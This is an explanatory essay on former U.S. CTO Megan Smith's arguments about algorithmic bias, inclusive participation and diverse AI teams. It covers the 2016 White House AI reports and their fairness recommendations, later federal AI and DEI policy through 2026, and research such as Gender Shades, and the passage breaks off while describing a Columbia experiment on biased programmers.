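# Megan Smith on inclusion, bias and diverse teams in AI

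## Megan Smith, her office and her argument about AI

Megan Smith is an American engineer and technology executive who was U.S. Chief Technology Officer (CTO) under President Barack Obama from September 2014 to January 2017. The CTO is a White House adviser on technology, data and innovation. In that post and since, Smith has argued that a wider range of people should build artificial intelligence (AI), and that its builders should guard against bias. Much of the written record comes from 2016, when the White House gathered public views on AI and published three reports bearing her signature.

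Smith makes three claims. First, a machine learning system learns its rules from examples, called training data, and will tend to treat people worse if those examples record past discrimination against them or leave them out. Algorithmic bias is the usual name for systematically worse or less fair results from a computer system for some groups than for others. Second, people who differ in sex, race, background or discipline should notice faults that a uniform team overlooks, ideally before the product ships. Third, people outside the usual circle of developers should help to build AI and decide what it is for.

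These claims are compatible, but none of them follows from the others. A company could clean up its training data using a team of men from a single university. A diverse team could build an accurate and fair product that the people subject to it never wanted. A government could ask the whole country for its opinion of AI without changing hiring at the laboratories. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Participation is also partly a question of values that no experiment could settle, since someone might hold that people deserve a say in the technology that governs them even if their input never caught an error.

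Smith's career helps explain why she joins the three. She took bachelor's and master's degrees in mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to her official White House biography, *Megan Smith*, she then led new business development at Google for nine years and became a vice president at Google[x], the company's laboratory for experimental projects. At Google she also co-created Women Techmakers, a programme to bring more women into technology. She therefore came to AI policy as an engineer and manager who had already worked on who gets to do technical jobs. The White House announced her appointment on September 4, 2014, and Primack (2014) reported in *Obama makes it official* that she would be the country's third CTO. After leaving government she founded shift7, a company that works on social, environmental and economic problems and has taken up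 the participation claim in its projects.

### What a CTO can do

The CTO works in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. The federal chief information officer, in the budget office, runs the government's computers, though the CTO's title might suggest otherwise. Aneesh Chopra, the first CTO, described the split to WorkScoop's *What is the US CTO* (2020) as "inside-outside", meaning the information officer would lead on technology inside government and the CTO would look outward.

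The post began with very little formal power. In June 2010 the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Chief Technology Officer in the Obama Administration* reported that it had no official job description or basis in statute, and that the president could fill it without a Senate vote. The report concluded that, without legal authority or a budget of its own, the office might depend largely on the president's mandate and on the holder's reputation and powers of persuasion. Congress has since added a clause on a Chief Technology Officer to the part of the U.S. Code that deals with OSTP. The office also grew. Chopra had three deputies and an assistant deputy, while a job description from around the end of Smith's term, the Center for Presidential Transition's *Chief Technology Officer*, lists a staff of 20 to 25 with four deputies. The duties it lists are to advise, coordinate, promote,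 engage and the like, and they include serving as an "evangelist" for technology.

Nothing in that list would let a CTO order a company to test a product for bias or tell a laboratory whom to hire. Smith could assign staff to a subject, hold meetings, get a topic into a White House report and give speeches, and she made her argument about AI in those ways.

Her office had a wide brief. The White House's *Office of the Chief Technology Officer* lists the future of AI among its topics, next to "big data, privacy, and civil rights", and elsewhere lists the diversity of the federal workforce and efforts to tackle unconscious bias. On the same page, Smith's office wrote that every policy team is stronger when it includes technologists alongside economists, lawyers, managers and scientists, and that leaving out one of those disciplines can lead to "sub-optimal outcomes". This claim is about diversity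 of discipline in teams that write policy, not software, but it follows the same reasoning as her claim about diverse teams, that a team misses problems when it lacks a kind of person who would notice them.

### The Stanford talk

Smith made the participation claim in her own words on June 23, 2016, as the government's keynote speaker at a Stanford University event on the future of AI. OSTP and Stanford co-hosted the event during a U.S. government entrepreneurship summit there that week. More than 300 people heard 15 speakers over four hours, according to Stanford Report's *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits* (2016).

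She began with the government's own uses of AI, which ranged from planning space missions to forecasting job growth. The larger challenge for government, she said, was to apply "humanity's greatest talent" to the development and direction of AI. She asked how to make sure "we are bringing everyone into this conversation", and previewed an initiative, to be announced the following Monday, through which anyone could give their views.

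Smith's phrase about talent can be read in two ways. It could mean that AI needs to recruit the best people, many of whom are missing from the field, or that it needs to draw on the talent of humanity at large by asking people for their views. The reporter took it the second way, paraphrasing it as a call to open up the discussion, and Smith's question about "everyone" supports that reading. But the paraphrase is the reporter's, since Stanford Report quoted only the phrase and the question directly and paraphrased everything else. Stanford streamed the event on its engineering school's Facebook page, and the school's short notice, Stanford Engineering's *Megan Smith*, directs readers to the recording. Neither the notice nor the Stanford Report account includes a transcript.

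Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who co-chaired the event, said that evening, "The future of AI is in the hands of those who make AI." The line is easily misattributed to Smith, who spoke before her. Li also said that the outcome would depend in part on more gender diversity in computer science. In the published account, Smith made no claim about the make-up of development teams. Li's co-chair, the bioengineer Russ Altman, shared Smith's concern about who benefits from AI. Three days earlier, he had said in Stanford Report's *Stanford and White House host experts to discuss future social benefits* (2016) that society should distribute AI's medical advances justly, so that they do not serve only a small fraction of people.

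### How the White House produced its 2016 reports

The Stanford event was a late addition to a programme the White House had announced in May, and became its fifth workshop. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* listed the original four: law and governance in Seattle on May 24, social good in Washington on June 7, safety and control in Pittsburgh on June 28, and near-term social and economic effects in New York on July 7. More than 2,000 people attended the five workshops in person, and over 3,500 more watched the Washington workshop online.

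The initiative that Smith previewed at Stanford appears to have been the request for information that OSTP issued in June, an open call for written comments on the topics of the workshops. It closed on July 22 with 161 responses, a respectable number for a technical consultation but a very small one for a call open to anyone. If the call opened on the Monday that Smith mentioned, people had less than four weeks to hear of it and respond. Felten and Lyons (2016), two members of Smith's staff, wrote that the responses came from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. OSTP published them on September 6. The report that followed did draw on the responses, noting a general view among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time.

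A new subcommittee on machine learning and AI wrote that report. The White House chartered the subcommittee in May under the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. Twenty departments and agencies, including NASA, the Social Security Administration and the CIA, had seats, as did seven White House offices. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of Smith's deputies, co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the Commerce Department's standards institute. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Smith, was executive secretary. The council's Committee on Technology reviewed the finished text and concurred with it.

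The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016, hereafter "the October report"), came out on October 12. Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, a summary from one of the workshop co-hosts, counted 23 recommendations, including several on fairness and one on the diversity of the AI workforce.

Two other reports are related to it. *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights* appeared at the start of May, before the first workshop. It came out of earlier White House work on big data, and its case studies cover credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* followed on December 20, 2016, and deals mainly with jobs. Staff from five offices wrote it: OSTP, the Office of Management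 and Budget, the Domestic Policy Council, the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Economic Council.

### Signing and writing

Smith signed the opening letter or preface of all three reports. In May her co-signers were Cecilia Muñoz, who directed the Domestic Policy Council, and DJ Patil, the government's chief data scientist. In October her only co-signer was John Holdren, the director of OSTP. In December she signed with Holdren, Muñoz, Jason Furman of the Council of Economic Advisers and Jeffrey Zients of the National Economic Council.

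The October letter comes closest to what Smith had said at Stanford in June. In it, Holdren and Smith hoped that industry, civil society and government would give everyone a chance to help build "an AI-enhanced society" and a share in its benefits. This goes further than the Stanford talk, where she wanted everyone included in a conversation. A government can arrange that by asking for comments, but helping to build depends on education, jobs and money, most of which a CTO doesn't control. The December letter similarly says that the benefits of AI should be "developed by and available to all".

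By signing the report, Smith publicly endorsed it as a whole, and it is fair to hold her to that. Her signature does not show who drafted a given sentence or whether she would have put it that way herself. An official can sign a long document while finding some passages too weak and others irrelevant. Holdren and Smith said in their letter that the subcommittee had developed the text, and the December signers credited the staff team.

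Even the letters look jointly drafted. The December letter opens with most of the October letter's first paragraph, lightly edited. It adds "economic inclusion" and "social welfare" to the list of fields that AI might improve, and calls human-level machine intelligence within 20 years "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely". The two additions would suit Smith's interests, but they would equally suit those of Muñoz, who had not signed the October letter.

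Readers at the time still took the signatures as a sign of authorship. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in mathbabe's *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), credited the May report to Smith, Patil and Muñoz, calling them its "authors". She also gave the report the title of the blog post that announced it. Federal News Network credits that post to the same three officials, which may explain the confusion. The post, which The Living Library reprinted in *Big Risks, Big Opportunities*, warns against re-encoding discrimination into algorithmic systems and recommends a broader and more diverse technical leadership. It is therefore better evidence of what Smith was willing to say about data and teams than the body of the report, though she shared the byline with two colleagues.

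The December report had a similar reception. emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016) described it as the combined views of five offices, including the CTO. That list matches the five signatures but not the five offices whose staff did the work, which include the Office of Management and Budget and don't list the CTO separately. The reviewer also found "weak wording and plenty of caveats", about what one would expect from a committee. If that is right, the error can also go the other way, and a cautious sentence in one of these reports may understate what Smith thought.

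Smith's signature was more than a formality. Felten and Lyons, who held two of the three named offices on the subcommittee, both worked for her, and AI and civil rights were on her office's own list of topics. She very probably had a hand in what the October report covered, and she had ample opportunity to object to what it said. The evidence does not show whether she shaped any particular passage. The Stanford quotations are hers alone, and the blog post and the letters are hers jointly. The recommendations, which she endorsed, belong to the subcommittee and the staff who wrote them.

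## Biased data and the fairness recommendations of 2016

Of Smith's three claims, the one about data was the most extensively documented in 2016. The first document was the May report, which she introduced with Muñoz and Patil. The report opens by disputing the idea that a system must be fair because it uses numbers. GovInsider's *US report warns on big data discrimination* quotes its warning against assuming that such systems are "objective simply because they are data-driven".

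The report finds two sources of problems, the inputs to an algorithm and the algorithm's design. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*, the input problems include incomplete, outdated or unrepresentative data sets, which pass their errors on to the systems that learn from them. The design problems include opaque and complex systems that reject people or narrow their options. Nextgov's *White House* (2016) retells a hiring example in which an employer tells its system that staff who live close to work tend to stay longer, and the system starts marking down applicants who live far away. Where neighbourhoods differ by race and income, that rule will favour some groups over others, even if every address on file is correct and staff who live nearby do tend to stay longer.

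According to the contents list reprinted by Data Science Central, the report's four case studies each have the same three parts: a problem, an opportunity and a challenge. The problem is always one that exists without big data. For instance, many Americans can't get affordable credit because their credit files are thin or missing, and traditional hiring screens out people who have the right skills. Data is a possible remedy, but applying it badly risks discrimination. The report's term for applying it well is "equal opportunity by design", which means attending to fairness throughout a product's life.

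The report's most concrete proposal, in a passage that O'Neil reproduced on mathbabe, is for research and development on "algorithmic auditing and external testing of big data systems". It also calls for work on machine learning systems that limit disparate impact, the legal term for when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group more than others. Elsewhere it supports letting people correct their data and appeal against decisions. These recommendations did not oblige any company to submit to an audit. Smith and her co-signers wrote in the blog post reprinted by The Living Library that the report's purpose was "not to offer remedies" but to identify issues and prompt conversation, research and action.

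Civil rights groups welcomed the May report, as shown by the title of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). The report explains well how biased data could hurt people, but two other readers found little evidence in it that this had happened. New (2016), in *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data*, complained that every harm in the case studies was hypothetical while several of the benefits were real, and thought this gave the fears too much credence. O'Neil liked the choice of cases but found them "spare on examples" of harm already under way, and referred readers to her forthcoming book for some.

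### Bail, risk scores and hiring

Smith raised the subject of bail herself that June, when the actor Gillian Jacobs interviewed her at the White House for *The Lenny Interview*. Jacobs asked what data-driven justice meant, and Smith described two efforts. One would divert minor offenders with mental-health problems out of the system, and the other would change pretrial detention so that low-risk people don't sit in jail only because they can't afford bail. When somebody is about to make that decision, she said, "how can we look around for tools and data that are not biased?"

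Smith was asking where to find good tools, and she did not say that the existing ones were biased. She wanted to use data to get people out of jail, and she hoped to improve on a practice in which freedom depends on money. On her terms, a fair test of a risk score would therefore compare it with cash bail and unaided judges as well as with an ideal of no bias. She also asked for both unbiased tools and unbiased data, which are separate requirements.

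Before the interview, on May 23, 2016, the news organisation ProPublica had published an investigation of one such tool, a commercial risk score that some judges used. In its October report, the National Science and Technology Council described this as a commonly cited example at the workshops. The council worded its account carefully, referring to "apparently biased" tools and to evidence "suggesting" racially biased scores. Judges used such tools in sentencing and bail hearings, and prison officials used them in assignment and parole decisions. The council also cited a report by the research group Upturn that questioned the fairness and efficacy of some predictive policing tools, but it offered no test of its own.

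The council wrote that criminal justice suffers from a lack of data and a lack of good data, and that with incomplete or biased data "AI can exacerbate problems of bias". For example, if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another with the same amount of crime, they will record more arrests there. A model trained on those arrests will then score the residents as riskier.

Hiring works in a similar way. An employer that trains a model on its past decisions teaches it whom the company chose, not necessarily who did the job well. If those decisions were biased, the model repeats the bias. The council's example was a system that looks for candidates who resemble past hires and so keeps selecting people like those already on the team.

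### A filter for fake names

Cleaning up the records would help in those cases, but not in an example the October report borrows from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Some online services require real names and use AI to detect false ones, so a genuine user can lose an account if the AI makes a mistake. Hardt imagined a model that learns to treat a first name as suspicious if nobody else in the data has it. The rule makes sense because people who invent names often choose fanciful ones. But it would also flag real names from a small ethnic group with its own set of first names, since many of them would appear only once.

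An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a service has 10,000 genuine users, 9,800 from a majority and 200 from a minority. Each group has 500 equally common first names, and no name appears in both groups. Each of the other 199 minority users has a 499/500 chance of having a different name from a given minority user, so that user's name is unique with probability (1 − 1/500)^199, or about 67%. For a majority user, the exponent is 9,799 and the probability is about three in a billion. If the filter rejects every unique name, it will wrongly reject about 134 of the 200 minority users and, almost certainly, nobody from the majority.

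The filter would still appear accurate. If 300 fake accounts were added, each with a one-off invented name, it would catch all of them. It would classify 98.7% of the 10,300 accounts correctly, compared with 97.1% for a service that lets everyone in. About 69% of the accounts it rejected would be fake, although fakes make up less than 3% of the total. A system trained for accuracy would therefore tend to learn the rule.

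Nobody in this example intended harm, and the data are representative, since the minority makes up 2% of both the sample and the user base. The filter hurts the minority because there are so few of them. With ten times as many users in the same proportions, the chance that a genuine minority name is unique falls to about 1.8%, and the filter rejects about 37 of the 2,000 minority users. The service could get the same improvement by collecting another 1,800 names from the minority only, which would make its data less representative but its filter fairer. Hardt also pointed to a more general form of the problem, which the council put in a footnote. Models usually become more accurate with more examples, so they may predict better for a majority than for a minority even when the sample mirrors the population.

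Real names are not equally common, and some people in a real majority have rare ones, so an actual filter would reject some majority users and the gap might be smaller. The thought experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it happens. That is enough to correct the simplest version of Smith's first claim, because sound data can also make a system biased. The post she signed in May allowed for this, since the causes it listed were "imperfect inputs, logic, probability, and people".

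To find the fault, someone would have to compare error rates group by group. Checking overall accuracy, or whether the data match the population, would not reveal it. The October report describes one suitable method, black-box testing, in which a tester feeds a system made-up inputs and watches what it does. Here the tester could submit genuine names from each group and count the rejections. At one of the workshops, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for something similar on a larger scale, with developers making a long list of possible bad outcomes and building a specialised test for each. His method would miss any bad outcome that nobody had thought of beforehand.

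### Recommendations 16, 17 and 18

The fairness part of the October report led to three recommendations, each aimed at a different audience.

Under Recommendation 16, federal agencies should be especially careful about the fairness and effectiveness of any AI system that makes or supports "consequential decisions about individuals", and should check both through "evidence-based verification and validation".

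Under Recommendation 17, federal agencies that give state and local governments grants to support AI systems for the same kind of decision should review the terms of those grants. The review is meant to ensure that, when federal money pays for an AI product, its results are transparent enough and there is evidence that it is effective and fair.

Recommendation 18 is that schools and universities should make ethics, and related topics in security, privacy and safety, an integral part of their courses on AI, machine learning, computer science and data science.

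All three recommendations use the word "should", and none creates a binding duty, sets a deadline or names a penalty. Recommendation 16 also leaves "fairness" undefined. Recommendation 17 could have had the most force, because grants come with conditions. An agency that followed it could have required a county court to produce evidence about its risk score, and Smith's worry about bail concerned county courts much more than any federal agency. Although hiring was one of the report's examples, none of the three mentions private employers or lenders. They remained subject to ordinary discrimination law.

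*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, came out with the report as a companion document. A separate task force wrote it, and its cover letter bears the names of two other officials, not Smith's. A passage on fairness acknowledges concern that AI systems that depend on large amounts of data could go wrong in ways that affect people by gender, age, race or economic class. It says researchers "must learn how to design these systems" so that people can interpret their decisions and examine them for bias, and that scientists must study how far justice and fairness can be built into a system. The plan places no duty on anyone who uses AI, and it leaves each agency to set its own research priorities. It fits a little awkwardly with the report, which asked agencies to ensure that their systems were fair,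 because it lists how to do that among the open research problems.

### Federal rules since 2016

Agencies now have binding instructions on much of what Recommendation 16 covers. The main ones are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. It concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights or access to housing, credit or employment.

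Before an agency uses a high-impact AI system, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. The assessment must cover the quality of the data, any information the data contain about legally protected groups, and plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it and, when appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

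An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small pilot projects, intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. The required practices also don't expressly include measuring error rates for each group, so an agency could test something like Hardt's filter, find it 98.7% accurate and miss the fault.

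The memorandum replaced one that the Biden administration had issued in 2024. Langevin (2026) compared the two in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists. Under the older version, agencies had to identify and mitigate effects on equity and fairness, monitor for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them opt out. Langevin describes the change as a move from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards. That is right about the opt-outs but somewhat too strong overall, since the newer assessment must still address unlawful discrimination before a system goes into use. The standard has narrowed from fairness in general to what the law forbids.

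Langevin's doubts about capacity are harder to answer. The rules leave each agency to build its own procedures, and small agencies may lack the staff to do so. One of her cases is the federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., whose AI governance body was still working out its procedures. The disputes over risk scores apply directly to that agency. Earlier administrations had this problem too. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier federal AI policies had required.

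OMB bases the 2025 memorandum chiefly on Executive Order 13960, which set principles for agencies' use of AI in December 2020, and Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, although its requirements resemble Recommendation 16 with "should" changed to "must". These orders go back only to the end of President Trump's first term, four years after the October report. The resemblance may exist because officials in both periods were responding to the same problem. Recommendation 17 has no obvious successor in the memorandum, which covers AI that agencies, or others acting on their behalf, develop, use or acquire. It would not ordinarily cover a risk score that a county buys with a federal grant.

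Since July 2025, federal policy has also used "bias" in another sense. On July 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (Axios, 2025) quotes him as saying at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order (Federal Register, 2025) cites one model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races, and another that answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate private models but, as a customer, has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy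 to ideology.

The first case would also count as bias in the 2016 sense, because the model treated a request differently depending on race. The second is a complaint about the views in a model's output. The order mostly addresses the second kind, and it doesn't help someone wrongly kept in jail because of a risk score.

An obvious objection to the order is that a government that can cancel contracts is a poor judge of which answers are ideological. Much depends on how officials apply the order. The OMB guidance of December 11, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), relies mainly on disclosure. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, summary documentation for the model, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests, but the guidance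 sets no score that a model must reach. It is therefore milder than the order's title suggests. But each agency must interpret "neutral" for itself, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its contracting staff in May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Like the April memorandum, it cites the 2020 order as a foundation. It applies automatically only to language models, so an agency buying a name filter or a risk score would have to decide whether to follow it.

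## Diverse teams as a safeguard against bias

Smith made her claim about teams most plainly in her June 2016 interview with Jacobs, who had heard companies complain that too few women and people of colour graduate in computer science. Smith replied that part of the problem was how those companies looked for candidates. She gave the example of the U.S. Digital Service, a group of technologists who work on federal websites and software. She said it had recruited in Miami, Atlanta, Pittsburgh, St. Louis and elsewhere, and now had a balance of men and women, with people of colour making up 40% of its management. She said its recruiters had done this "knowing that gender and racially diverse teams make better products", especially products that reflect the people they are for.

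She also described developer conferences she had worked on in the private sector. Women rose from 8% of attendees to more than 20% after the organisers deliberately invited qualified women who might have thought they didn't belong.

These examples are a fair answer to the complaint about supply, because they suggest that an organisation can find more women and people of colour if it looks for them. But they don't show whether diverse teams build better products, because Smith did not compare the service's software with anything a less diverse team had built. "Better" is also vague. A product might suit more of its users, contain fewer errors or make more money, and the make-up of the team could affect one of these without affecting the others.

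In the same interview, Smith said it is "proven" that a company with at least three women on its board has better financial performance. The evidence is much weaker than that. Corinne Post and Kris Byron's 2015 meta-analysis of 140 studies found slightly higher accounting returns at companies with more women on the board, but almost no relationship with stock-market performance. In the same year, Jan Luca Pletzer and colleagues pooled 20 studies covering 3,097 companies and found an average correlation of about 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither analysis establishes three as a threshold. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the women improved the results or successful companies appointed more women. Both analyses also concern boards, which are very different from teams that train models.

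### Raising the Floor

Smith brought Laura Weidman Powers into OSTP for six months in 2016 to work on diversity in the technology sector. Powers had co-founded Code2040, a non-profit with the same aim. On November 28 the two published *Raising the Floor*, a guide for employers. According to *Learning Diversity from the U.S. Government* (McGirt, 2016), they conducted dozens of interviews for the guide and drew on what federal agencies had learned since an August 2011 executive order on diversity in their own workforce. In an introduction quoted by Above the Law (2016), Smith and Powers said they hoped the guide would help employers make their staff "more reflective of the communities you serve".

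*Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Science and Technology* (2016), a long table from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, contains the guide's recommendations on leadership, retention and advancement, hiring, and the wider talent ecosystem. Each action comes with data to track. For instance, an employer should list only the skills a job requires, and should record who applies, who passes each screen and who accepts an offer. The advice about skills fits a claim Jacobs had heard Smith make before, that women apply for a job if they meet seven of ten requirements while men apply with three.

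Most of the data in the table are about staff. One exception is a count of the products, programmes and policies that originate in employee resource groups, which bring together staff who share an identity. An employer could follow the whole table and still not know whether its products had become any fairer.

The table is "not intended to be prescriptive" and offers strategies that "have led to success for some". Its advice on unconscious-bias training is a little bolder. In June, Smith had told Jacobs that such training was at a very early stage and that "we don't know how to mitigate bias". Five months later, the table's advice to employers was to plan to make the training mandatory for as many staff as possible, though also to measure its effects.

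That caution had largely gone by 2024. Smith, Sigur and Ahira (2024), in *Endless Talent Is the American Dream*, reprinted a condensed version of the guide and wrote that its practices "have been demonstrated to work across organization size and industry domain". They also cited a "compelling accumulation of data" that diverse teams are more innovative, productive and profitable. Their source was a page on the jobs website Glassdoor that rounds up studies. The article describes many projects that Smith and her co-authors admire, but it doesn't compare employers that used the guide with those that didn't.

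### The diversity passages of the 2016 reports

The National Science and Technology Council described the AI workforce in a passage of the October report headed "The Diversity Challenge". Women were 18% of computer science graduates, down from a peak of 37% in 1984, and 13.7% of participants at NIPS 2015, one of that year's largest AI research conferences. The council also cited Textio, a company that applies AI to the wording of job adverts. Textio had analysed 78,768 engineering listings and scored each sector for gender bias. The bias towards men in adverts for machine intelligence software engineers was more than twice as strong as in any other sector.

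The council wrote that African Americans, Hispanics and other minorities were also "severely underrepresented", but gave no figures for them. It acknowledged that nobody consistently reported the demographics of the AI workforce. The figures for women are proxies, because they count graduates and conference attendees rather than the developers of a given product.

The council's argument for diversity came from the public comments. Commenters wanted AI to be produced "by and for diverse populations", and the council agreed that a broader range of experience, backgrounds and opinions helps avoid the harms of narrowly focused development, including biased algorithms. It conceded that there was only "some research" on how a lack of diversity affects the design of AI, and said that more would be beneficial.

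Recommendation 14 is in keeping with that concession. Under it, two of the council's subcommittees and its committee on science education would study the AI workforce pipeline and work out how to bring about "an appropriate increase" in the number, skill and diversity of AI workers. The recommendation includes no target, deadline or request to employers. A pipeline study looks at how people enter a field and why they leave, so it could be excellent without testing the commenters' argument that diverse teams build fairer systems.

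In December the Executive Office of the President repeated much of this passage with more confidence. It called diversity in AI "a key part in addressing potential barriers stemming from algorithmic bias" and wrote, "Research has shown that diverse groups are more effective at problem solving" than homogeneous ones. The October report had asked for more research on AI teams.

President Obama had already used the sentence about problem solving, word for word, in a memorandum of October 5, 2016 on the national security workforce, which the American Presidency Project reproduces. The December report added a footnote with two sources, a report by the consultancy McKinsey on diversity and company performance and a 2009 meta-analysis by Aparna Joshi and Hyuntak Roh of 39 studies covering 8,757 teams. Joshi and Roh found that the direct effects of diversity on performance were very small, and that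 the effects depended a good deal on industry and occupation. This is weak support for such an unqualified claim, and neither source is about bias in software.

The December report makes a better argument a paragraph later, when it returns to hiring software that favours applicants who resemble existing staff. It argues that a more diverse workforce would make such software fairer by improving its training data, regardless of who wrote the code. This argument applies only to systems that learn from data about an employer's own staff, and it is an example of Smith's claim about data.

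Both reports also called for a larger pool of talent for a growing field. That is a good reason to recruit more widely even if diverse teams turn out to be no better at catching bias.

### Federal diversity policy since 2025

President Trump has since revoked the memorandum that contained the problem-solving sentence. His Executive Order 14173 of January 21, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025), also revoked the 2011 order behind much of the material in *Raising the Floor* and a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action. It required the Labor Department office that oversees contractors to stop promoting diversity and encouraging "workforce balancing" by race or sex.

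A day earlier, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (Trump, 2025) had described the government's diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes as illegal and immoral. The order directed OMB to end all of them and required agencies to list the staff who worked on them. Those staff then lost their jobs.

The January 21 order reaches private AI companies through their government contracts. Each contractor must certify that it runs no DEI programme that breaks federal anti-discrimination law. The order also makes compliance with that law material to payment, so a false certificate could be expensive. A later order, issued on March 26, 2026, bars contractors from "racially discriminatory" DEI activity. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., sued to block it, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*. Wiessner (2026)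 reports in *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* that a federal judge declined on October 14, 2026, to block the administration's effort to end contractors' DEI initiatives.

The January 2025 orders do not forbid companies from having diverse teams. Some of Smith and Powers's advice also looks safe, such as cutting unnecessary requirements from job adverts, because it treats every applicant alike. Their suggestion to base managers' pay partly on diversity results is legally riskier, and they had already qualified it with "to the extent legally permissible". A cautious contractor might drop both because the orders don't make clear what they prohibit.

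### Ways a diverse team could reduce bias

In its October report, the council called it a misconception that bias enters an algorithm "if and only if" its developers are biased, consciously or not. In practice, it wrote, "unbiased developers with the best intentions can inadvertently produce systems with biased results", because they may not understand the system well enough to prevent them. Hardt's name filter is an example. If the council is right, replacing prejudiced developers with fair-minded ones would leave much of the problem in place, and diverse teams have to help in some way other than by being less prejudiced.

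Diversity might help people notice failures. The October report describes a photo-captioning model that labelled some close-up photos of dark-skinned faces "gorilla". This was contrary to its developers' values, and the model had done well on a high percentage of all photos in tests. The council thought extensive testing on human faces might have prevented the error if "people who could recognize unacceptable outcomes" had looked at some of the results.

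Almost anyone would have recognised the outcome in this case as unacceptable, so the harder part was getting such a photo in front of a reviewer. Suppose the model makes the error on one in 1,000 photos of dark-skinned people, and that these are 5% of all photos. A reviewer who checks 1,000 photos at random has about a 5% chance of seeing the error. If all 1,000 photos are of dark-skinned people, the chance rises to about 63%. A dark-skinned engineer might well find the fault in an afternoon by trying the model on family photos, but a white engineer who checked 1,000 photos of dark-skinned people would also have about a 63% chance of seeing it.

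In the best-known case, someone outside the companies concerned noticed the bias. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that face-detection software did not register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Their audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), found that the worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini also founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which Smith has advised.

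*Gender Shades* is good evidence that the person affected by a fault may be the one who notices it. It is weaker evidence for diverse development teams, because we don't know whether a dark-skinned woman employed at one of the companies would have found the fault, or whether her managers would have listened. Smith told *Increment* magazine in 2019 that the more inclusive a team is, "the better you are at listening to each other", but she was speaking from experience and cited no study.

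A diverse team might also ask different questions. Smith likes to tell a story about Lou Gerstner, who ran IBM in the 1990s and noticed that his management team was not very diverse. According to Stackpole's *Former United States CTO*, Gerstner had his executives work with eight employee groups, including ones for women and veterans, and ask each how IBM could connect with customers, suppliers and employees from its community. Testing for errors would not lead anyone to ask that question. Similarly, someone with an unusual name might ask whether a service needs a filter for fake names at all, while everyone else is trying to make the filter more accurate. Asking such questions is perhaps the most valuable thing a diverse team could do, and it is the hardest to measure, because there is no error rate to compare when a question changes the product.

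Finally, people with different backgrounds might make different mistakes, which would partly cancel out when a team combines their work. This effect is the easiest to test, and a group at Columbia University has done so.

### The Columbia experiment

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application, and apply it to 20,000 new people. The researchers had real test scores for those people from an international survey of adult skills, so they could check all 8.2 million predictions. They also had the programs score pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex. About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded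 homework, and the rest were freelancers.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received training data with realistic gaps in who was included. *Biased Programmers?* (2020), a conference abstract for the experiment, describes this as a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Another group received representative data. The remaining two received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also received a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

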